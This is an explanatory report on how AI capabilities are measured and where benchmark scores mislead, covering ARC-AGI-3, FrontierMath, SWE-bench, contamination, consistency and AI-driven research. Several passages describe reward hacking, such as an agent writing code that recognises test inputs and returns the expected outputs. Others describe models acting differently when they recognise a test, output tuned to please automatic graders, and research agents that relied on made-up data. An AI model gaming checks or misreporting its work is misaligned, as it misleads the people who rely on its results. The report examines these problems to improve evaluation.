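When the benchmark came out, Chollet said that rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* suggested that it could serve as a canary. Chollet made his prediction before the scores rose, so it is more credible than an interpretation offered afterwards. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says that mastering the benchmark was never meant to be "proof of achieving AGI". The benchmark's games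 are small, they always respond the same way to the same action, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most work outside a game.

The games may also have been less new to the models than they seemed. Keeping them private stops a model from memorising solutions, but a developer can still train it on many similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, deliberately or not. Live Science also reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found Astra worse than its predecessor at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents, despite its improvement on the games. If learning unfamiliar games quickly is a strong canary, progress on it should eventually be followed by progress in other areas, though a few months may be too soon to tell.

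The benchmark still separates weaker models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for instance, scored 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but 2.55% on the third. The benchmark is no longer useful for testing frontier models, and ARC Prize's results through late November include no fourth version. The foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

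### Very hard mathematics

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, tests reasoning with math problems that require a great deal of knowledge but are meant to be so difficult and unfamiliar that knowledge alone won't be enough. Mathematicians write the problems for the test, and nearly all of them are kept private. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check and that a model is unlikely to guess. Tier 4, the hardest part, consists of research-level problems.

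*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and afterwards solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different problem sets, because in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

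The change can't explain most of the rise. A score of 5% on the original set meant two or three correct answers, which would be at most 7% of 43. Corrected answer keys might have raised the score further by crediting any right answers previously marked wrong, but hardly enough to bring it near 97.6%.

FrontierMath uses a program to check only the final answer, so it measures whether a system can find answers to very hard questions, but not how many of those answers the system could justify. For example, a mathematician who guesses a pattern from small cases and extends it may get the right number without being able to prove that the pattern holds.

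Performance on hard mathematics also turned out to be fairly independent of performance on unfamiliar games. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, but the model scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, with the Standard harness.

### Variable binding

None of these scores directly measures the canaries that Cremer and Whittlestone proposed. One of those canaries was symbol-like representation, which includes variable binding. Researchers traditionally test binding by checking whether a system can recombine parts it already knows. For example, someone who learns the made-up verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice" and "dax and then jump", because the rules for "twice" and "and then" work for any verb.

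*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced the SCAN benchmark, which tests whether a system can understand familiar words in new combinations. The system has to translate simple commands, such as "jump twice", into a series of actions. In the best-known version, the training data includes "jump" only on its own, but includes other verbs in many combinations. The networks of the time could correctly translate only about 1% of the new commands that combined "jump" with other words. They had apparently learned "walk twice" and "run twice" without learning a general rule for "twice" that they could apply to "jump".

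COGS, which Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, tests whether a system can interpret familiar English words and structures in new combinations. The system translates each sentence into a logical description of who did what. A noun such as "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Networks got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16% to 35% of those that required new combinations.

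Later work weakened the conclusion that neural networks can't do this at all. Lake and Baroni trained a standard network on a stream of small tasks in which words kept changing meaning, and reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it handled new words in both tests almost perfectly. But the network still failed completely when a test required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than it had seen in training.

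SCAN and COGS worked because researchers controlled all of the networks' training data. It is hard to show that a combination is new to a large language model, because almost any short phrase, including "jump twice", may be in its training data. Researchers have therefore started to look for binding inside the models.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models sentences stating that Alice lives in the capital of one country and Bob in the capital of another. They found that a model marks each person and the matching country with a shared internal tag, a pattern of numbers they call a binding ID. To check that the model uses these tags, they swapped them without changing the text, and the model then matched Alice with Bob's country. Interventions like this are stronger evidence than a correlation between a pattern and right answers, because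 they show that the pattern affects the answer.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small network on programs made of assignments such as a = 3 and b = a, where it had to follow chains up to four steps long. The network first guessed among the numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and learned to follow the chains only after further training. A benchmark score taken during the shortcut stage would have shown partial success at variable binding, although the network was hardly binding variables at all.

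Yang, Campbell and colleagues, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how models follow rules such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first. They traced this ability to groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text. Early heads turn the words into abstract placeholders based on which words match. Middle heads predict the next placeholder, and later heads retrieve the word that belongs to it. This is quite close to what Cremer and Whittlestone meant by a symbol-like representation, and it developed without anyone designing it.

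But the mechanism has limits, so binding in these models is a matter of degree. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports that models often retrieve a bound item by its position in the list, which becomes unreliable in the middle of the list as the number of items grows. The models compensate with two other methods, one of which looks up the item through its partner. A person who knows that X stands for 3, by contrast, doesn't usually lose track because there are 20 other variables on the page.

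ARC-AGI-3 offers some less direct evidence from newer models. While playing, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, in which "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Claude Opus 5 translating games into algebraic notation and writing its own equations for reflections. These models can clearly use symbols well in writing, but that doesn't show that they represent the game the same way internally.

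### Hidden causes, rules and beliefs

Positing unobservables is a canary capability in which a system explains what it sees by something it can't see. Tests of this capability require the system to infer hidden causes, hidden rules or other people's mental states.

Tests of causal reasoning often give the system too much information. In Corr2Cause, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, the system reads which variables are correlated and decides whether a causal claim follows. The 17 language models they tested did little better than chance. Extra training raised the scores, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. The test helps separate inference from familiar phrasing, but the question lists all the variables, so the system never has to propose one.

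One test of causal reasoning is adapted from an experiment in child psychology. A machine lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are placed on it, and an object's appearance doesn't reveal whether it is a blicket. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) let language models choose which objects to try. The models usually identified the blickets when one blicket was enough to turn on the light, but struggled when it took two together, even with equally good evidence. Human adults have a similar bias, so the models may have picked it up from human-written text.

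ARC-AGI-3 hides both the rules and the goal, and the player learns about them only from the effects of its actions, so the benchmark tests a form of positing unobservables. In a separate test with a code interpreter, Astra wrote programs that modelled each game. For a maze with moving guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. *Schema* (2026) uses the same strategy by design, with agents that write programs to discover how an unknown environment works. An explicit program is good evidence that a model has inferred a hidden rule, because researchers can read the program and test it on new cases, though it only shows what the model can do with its tools.

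ARC Prize and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* disagree about what made these games hard. The latter's title attributes the difficulty to perception rather than planning, and a person does see a picture where a model may receive rows of numbers. ARC Prize argues that Claude Opus 4.6 must have been able to read the grid, because a harness built at Duke University raised its score on one game from 0% to 97.1%. But the model still scored 0% on another game with the same harness, and one success can't show that its perception was adequate in every game. If perception was the main obstacle, the rise in scores since March may reflect less progress in finding hidden rules than it seems to.

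The other common subject of reasoning tests is what people believe. In a typical false-belief task, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the system has to say what someone who has only read the label thinks is inside. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent, and the model he tested still answered "chocolate", probably because it recognised the familiar story. This is the same kind of controlled change as altering the numbers in the handshake problem.

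A system may also correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use that when predicting what they will do. In *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a shopper picks up a closed can of mouldy crisps. Most models correctly said that she didn't know about the mould, but many then predicted that she would report it instead of paying. Models from late 2026 may well do better on both tests, but higher scores might again come from recall, since the tests and their answers have been public for years.

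### What behaviour can't settle

Cremer and Whittlestone's claim about symbol-like representations concerned a system's internal workings, and their claim about unobservables also assumed that the system has a concept representing the hidden thing. Nearly all benchmarks measure only behaviour, but different internal processes can produce the same answers on a test and very different ones elsewhere.

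In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets accurately. A physicist would do this by positing gravity, which nobody can see. To test whether the network had done something similar, they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. It got the forces wrong, and the law that best described its answers was physically meaningless and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned shortcuts for predicting orbits, so its accuracy on the original test would have wrongly suggested that it understood gravity.

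A canary is supposed to predict abilities that nobody has tested yet, so it matters whether a network that predicts orbits understands gravity. It wouldn't matter if accurate orbits were the only goal. A network that understands gravity should also handle tides and falling stones, whereas one that relies on shortcuts for orbits probably can't. Behavioural tests can detect this difference, but only if they go beyond the original task, as the tests by Vafa and colleagues did.

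Most internal studies examine small or openly available models on short artificial texts, and the mechanisms they find may play no part when a model reads a real document such as a contract. These studies are most convincing when they connect a mechanism to an ability that matters. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does this for belief tracking, using simple stories in which two characters each change something and may not see what the other does. Llama-3-70B tagged each character, object and state, and used the tags to retrieve what a given character believed. When the story said that one character could see the other, the model used a further tag to update the observer's beliefs.

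In that model, tracking beliefs depended on variable binding. If the same holds for other models, an experiment instead of an expert's opinion would support an arrow from one of Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries to another. Researchers could test the arrow by disabling the binding mechanism in a model and checking which benchmark scores fall. Outsiders can do this with open models but not with Astra, because they can't access its weights or the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

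## When does a high score not show the capability?

A high score doesn't show a capability if the system could have earned it in some other way, or if success on the test doesn't carry over to other work. Suppose a system solves 90% of a set of programming problems, and its developer concludes that it can do a programmer's job. The developer assumes that the problems and the marking are correct, that the system had never seen the answers, and that it solved the problems in the intended way. The developer also assumes that the result is due to the model and not to the software or budget around it, that the system would succeed again, and that success on these problems predicts success at work. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion may be wrong even though the system did score 90%.

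This is a concern about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of traits they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

### Faulty problems and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark of 500 problems, each taken from a real bug that programmers reported and fixed in an open-source project. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. The fix passes if it satisfies a set of automatic tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after having each of 1,699 candidate problems checked by three experts.

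That check missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that were not in the report. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name used in the original fix but not in the report, so correct fixes that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one original fix addressed three faults, but the model's instructions described only one of them.

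The 59.4% is a share of the problems that models found hard, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so most of their remaining failures may have been caused by flaws in the benchmark. A score well above 84% would have been a reason to suspect that a model had such knowledge.

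Expert vetting also missed many errors in FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. Very hard tests are especially prone to such errors because few people can check them. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

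Checking benchmarks for errors takes less work with AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Letting models check the tests that will be used on them carries some risk, since a model might flag an answer just because it differs from the model's own. Epoch AI therefore had people review the flagged problems before it published corrected scores.

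### Problems the model has already seen

Contamination means that a system's training data contains test items or their answers. It was likely in SWE-bench Verified because the problems, fixes and related discussion were public. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One problem depended on a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. The model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

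OpenAI tested for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about every problem. GPT-5 could see the official fix and had 15 turns to elicit details that the other model shouldn't have been able to produce. A judge model rated the replies for signs of memorization, and for the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact wording from the instructions for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only the problem's ID, produced the line numbers of a change.

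This method can prove that a model has seen an item, but not that the model hasn't seen it, since a model may use something it has learned without being able to recite it. Another approach is to write new problems of the same kind and compare scores on the old and new sets. Models do noticeably worse on new problems written to resemble GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, probably because the original questions leaked into their training data. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a permanent version of this check, in which the test-makers publish most of their expert-level questions and keep a private set. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably overfitted to them.

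Developers sometimes have access to a benchmark's private questions. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders can't rule it out.

The best protection against a model having already seen the answers is to ask questions that nobody has answered yet. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by late October, but Epoch AI reports that the training data of every model it had evaluated ended in June or earlier, before any of the solutions existed. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved almost all of FrontierMath Tier 4, scored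 3% on these problems, or about two of the 68.

Solving an unsolved problem is good evidence of ability, but we can learn little about a model's ordinary mathematical skill from a low score on such problems. A model that fails an Erdős problem has done no worse than everyone else who has tried it, whereas failing a school mathematics question shows a weakness, because children can answer it.

### Passing without doing the work

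When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above about 70%, so models that score higher must have passed some of the broken tasks. They may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions left out. In other cases, the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Human reviewers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%. A score of 80% on SWE-Bench Pro therefore includes some undeserved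 passes, and some of the failures are undeserved too.

An incomplete fix may be a model's best attempt rather than cheating. Reward hacking is more worrying, because the system has learned to satisfy the marking scheme instead of doing the task. For example, a programming agent might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Training can encourage this if the developer rewards the model for passing tests, because it gets the same reward when it cheats. Cheating has also affected the runs that researchers use to estimate time horizons.

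It is hard to write a test that rejects bad solutions without also rejecting good ones that the test-maker didn't think of. Human graders can judge a whole solution on its merits, as trained reviewers do in OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, but this takes a lot of time and money. Mathematics has a better option in the proof checker Lean, which rejects invalid proofs, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

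### The model, the harness and the budget

The same model can get very different scores with different software. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a difference Live Science attributes to two different harnesses. Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to test whole systems, concede that if intelligence is a property of the system, a model becomes more intelligent when somebody improves its harness, much as a person would by picking up a calculator.

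Shared software makes scores easier to compare. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) converts existing benchmarks to run on common infrastructure and checks each conversion on a sample of tasks. For a knowledge test with 210,630 questions in 15 languages, the sample was 150 questions, ten per language, in five trials. A sample this size should catch a badly broken conversion but could miss a score difference of a few points.

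Using a common harness doesn't settle which tools a model should have. Harbor's version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, allows internet access, so a model may score high by searching for answers instead of remembering them.

The budget matters as well, because a fixed one stops a developer from raising the score simply by spending more. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a model can use Python and has up to a million tokens per problem. Once it has used 660,000, it has to submit an answer in its next message. On FrontierMath Erdős, each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time.

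However, any budget favours some models over others. With a limit in dollars, a cheaper model can do more reasoning than an expensive one, so a price cut could raise a model's score without any change to the model. A token limit avoids this but penalises a model that reasons at length, even if each token costs almost nothing. Publishing scores at several budgets would be more useful to someone watching for a canary. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, the test has not reached the model's limit.

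### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt or count its best attempt out of several. Neither shows whether it can be relied on. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, the two extremes for k attempts are:

chance of at least one success (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time (pass^k) = p^k

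The table shows how far apart they are for four attempts.

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | Over 99.99% | 89% |

Google DeepMind launched a benchmark of this difference, *Humanity's First Exam*, in November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). It tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. For the main score, a model has to consistently answer all four versions in a family correctly.

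The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. When they had to succeed every time, they averaged 85.8%, and the best model scored 92.4%. The difference was much greater for weaker models. One model scored 18.6% for consistency but at least 98.5% when one success was enough.

The best model's 8% error rate is higher than it would be on a random sample of easy everyday tasks, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for questions that people would be shocked to see an advanced model fail. Pictures account for much of the difficulty too, since 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where they were. Letting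 models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

The test is well protected against some of the problems described above. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 432 of the 544 questions are private. The researchers calculate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole families of question versions, because a model that fails one version of a question is more likely to fail the others. With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% is probably uncertain by four or five points either way, so small differences between the top models mean little.

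Small error rates matter most in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it will fail a 23-step task slightly more often than not. This estimate is pessimistic, because real agents often notice and correct their mistakes. But it shows why a company might not let a model process its invoices, even if the model almost never gets an easy question wrong.

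Whether one success is enough depends on what the canary is supposed to warn of. An attacker who can easily try again needs to get into a network only once, so a success rate of 25% is already dangerous. An AI that replaces an accountant has to succeed nearly every time. Researchers should therefore look at the best of several attempts when testing for dangerous capabilities, and at consistency when testing for the automation of work.

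Even a perfect record over a few attempts leaves some doubt about a model's true success rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model got in on all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times out of 12 about one time in 20. That uncertainty hardly matters for an attack, but it would matter a great deal if the task were to defend the network.

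### Does the score predict anything outside the test?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of construct validity in this field, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts checked those, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

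| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, which is common for broad terms such as "harmlessness". The experts also found that 38.2% of the benchmarks reused questions from human exams or earlier benchmarks. This is a problem because an exam for people may leave out the tasks that models do badly. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

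Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Test-makers should define the capability precisely, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range of the capability. If they reuse data, they should explain its limitations. They should also check for contamination and hold back some questions, report statistical uncertainty, study models' mistakes, and explain why the test is a valid measure of the capability.

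They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It has clear definitions and original questions, but no private set and no error analysis. It also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of the three the model lacked. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics. Citing the score as evidence of logical reasoning in general is a problem.

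When two of the review's experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses many benchmarks from companies and specialist journals. More importantly, it examines how people build and describe benchmarks, not whether the scores predict anything. A benchmark without a written definition may still be a good test, and following all eight recommendations doesn't guarantee that the scores will predict how a system does at work.

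In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, ranked the models on each one, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate capabilities, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than a reasoning test agrees with a knowledge test. This pattern often did not hold for the 17 capability benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format agreed more closely than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing.

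BBQ is a test of social bias, but it seemed to measure reasoning more than bias. Models' rankings for accuracy on it were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias, so a model could look less prejudiced just because it has become better at reasoning.

As in Krakauer's study of the general factor, the high agreement may partly come from comparing strong models with weak ones, since the open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Until researchers find clearer differences among models of similar strength, a rise in a "reasoning" score is weak evidence that reasoning in particular has improved, which is what someone tracking a specific canary needs to know.

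The only way to find out whether a system can do a job is to test it on that job. Burnell and colleagues, whose own scheme relies on cognitive tests, regard such trials as essential before anyone uses a system. If the system fails, cognitive tests can help explain why.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, if a hospital's funding depends on short waiting lists, managers can shorten the lists by making it harder to join them. Benchmark scores affect AI developers' sales and reputations, so developers face similar pressure to raise scores without improving the capability being measured.

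Selection can inflate a score without any dishonesty. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a training method that are all equally good, and random variation moves each version's score by about two points. The best of the 20 will score nearly four points above the average by luck alone. The developer keeps that version and reports its score, but the advantage disappears on a new test. Bean and colleagues describe the same process across the field, where researchers keep the methods that do well on a popular benchmark until those methods fit it unusually well. They regard this as a form of contamination, even though no test question has entered the training data.

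Developers also choose which results to publish. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi thinks that OpenAI selected its charts for GPT-6.2 Astra partly because they made its models look cheap for their performance. He also finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He says most user feedback has been negative. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but Goodhart's law would lead us to expect it from a model trained against automatic graders.

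Training towards a test can improve the underlying capability as well as performance specific to that test, just as a student who practises on past papers learns some mathematics along with the examiners' habits. Evaluators can tell the two apart by using a test that the developer wasn't aiming at. If scores rise on a popular programming benchmark but not on new problems of similar difficulty, most of the improvement is specific to the benchmark.

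### When a test hides a capability

A low score can be just as misleading as a high one. The faults in SWE-bench Verified made models look worse at programming than they were. The errors in FrontierMath made them look worse at mathematics, because a model could get a problem right and lose the mark when the official answer was wrong. In Bean and colleagues' sample, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, so a model that solves a problem but misplaces a bracket may get no credit.

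A poor prompt, a small budget or a bad harness can lower a model's score. So can the safeguards that make a public model refuse certain requests, which is why AISI tested versions of OpenAI's models without them. Even so, according to Engadget, AISI stressed that its results are a lower bound on what the models can do. It had expected its simulated network to resist every model released in 2026. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can raise or lower their scores.

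A model that breaks into a well-designed test network without help has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may have it too if the tester didn't find the right way to ask. For an early warning, missing a real capability is usually worse than raising a false alarm, because nobody prepares for it. A tester who wants to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore try several prompts and harnesses, allow a generous budget, and read the failed attempts to see what went wrong.

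### When flawed benchmarks still give the right ranking

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that a test doesn't have to be perfect to show which of two systems is better. For example, Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised the models' scores but left their rankings broadly the same.

A flawed benchmark can still rank models correctly if the flaws affect all of them equally. Suppose 30% of the tasks are broken and can't be solved. A model that can solve 60% of the sound tasks will score 42%, and a model that can solve 50% will score 35%, so the better model is still ahead. But if the weaker model has memorised the expected answers to half of the broken tasks, it gains 15 points and comes out ahead with 50%. Wrong answer keys in a private test mostly don't affect the ranking, because no model is especially likely to give the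 same wrong answers. Contamination, reward hacking and differences between harnesses can distort it, because they can help one model much more than another.

The difference between the models' scores also has to be larger than the random variation. Broken tasks shrink that difference, from ten points to seven in the example above. The leading models are often within a few points of each other, so their order on a flawed benchmark can easily be due to chance.

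Agreement between benchmarks helps show a capability only if the benchmarks have different weaknesses. If five tests use multiple-choice questions from public websites, the same model may score highest on all of them because it is good at multiple choice or was trained on those websites. Desai and colleagues' results on answer formats suggest this is a real risk. The evidence is more convincing if the same model ranks first on a private mathematics test, an unfamiliar game and a set of tasks marked by professionals, but even this may show only that the model is better in general, not that it is better at the one capability the tests were supposed to measure.

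A correct ranking is enough for a company choosing between two models, but not for a canary, because a warning depends on how much a system can do, whatever its rank. A benchmark can rank five agents that all lose track of a company's accounts within a week as clearly as five that could manage those accounts for a year.

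## How is AI's contribution to AI research measured?

AI companies and outside researchers use four main measures of AI's contribution to AI research. They count how often AI succeeds at research tasks, estimate how much of the work it does, measure how much more productive it makes individuals, and compare the overall pace of progress with the pace before. These are easy to confuse, but AI can do well on the first three without speeding up overall progress much. For example, a vegetable-chopping machine may chop well, do all of a restaurant's chopping and save each cook an hour a day, but the restaurant may still serve hardly any more meals because the oven was already full.

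Many people now watch AI's ability to speed up AI research more closely than any other capability, because it could bring the others sooner. In Cremer and Whittlestone's graph, it would have an arrow to nearly every other node. It could also lead to recursive self-improvement, in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* argues that AI companies should have to track and publish signs of this loop.

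The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may also be weak. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that improving AI faces diminishing returns at every step, even if AI does all the research. He says that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. If he is right, research could speed up without continuing to accelerate.

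### A large gain on part of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 30 writing code, 30 waiting for experiments to finish, and 40 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the coding takes 2.5 days and the project takes 72.5, so the project is only 1.4 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 70 days.

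In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the speed-up of the whole is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part twice as fast | That part 12 times as fast | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 55% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.7 | 10 |

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But when code takes less effort to produce, researchers write more of it and run analyses they would once have skipped. The formula leaves out this extra work, which has some value, but usually less than the work they were already doing, or they would have done it before.

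### Success on research tasks

OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

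An agent with a 46% success rate saves less than 46% of a person's time, because someone has to check which attempts succeeded. If a task takes a person three hours and checking the agent's work takes one, trying the agent first takes 2.6 hours on average, a saving of about 13%. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Automatic tests also miss some problems. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

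Most research tasks in benchmarks have a clear goal that a program can check, but much of a researcher's job is deciding which goal is worth pursuing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes "shadow evaluations" that a Princeton-led team ran to test agents on this kind of work. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for their main research questions and gave the questions to agents, which couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

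R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power. They read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rejected both. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, often based on poor or made-up data. When the AI tools that reviewed their drafts pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. They also spent less than half their budgets.

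Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the criticisms are supported by the agents' logs, which show that agents gave up on promising directions while they still had money and time left.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried another way of testing research ability, by having agents try to rediscover a training method that people had found. The best agent reached about 35% of the human gain. For example, if the human method had cut a training run by 40 hours, an agent that reached 35% of the gain would cut it by 14 hours. Unlike an open question, a known discovery gives researchers a human result to compare with. However, a model may have read about the method in training, so a low score on such a test is more convincing than a high one. Partial scores are also hard to interpret,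 because an agent could get some of the gain by adjusting ordinary settings without coming close to the original idea.

### The share of the work done by AI

The easiest measure for companies to collect is the share of their code that AI writes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's main products and systems by August 2026. But code is only part of research, and a longer program isn't necessarily more useful.

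Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover research as a whole. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so the index depends partly on how accurate those ratings are.

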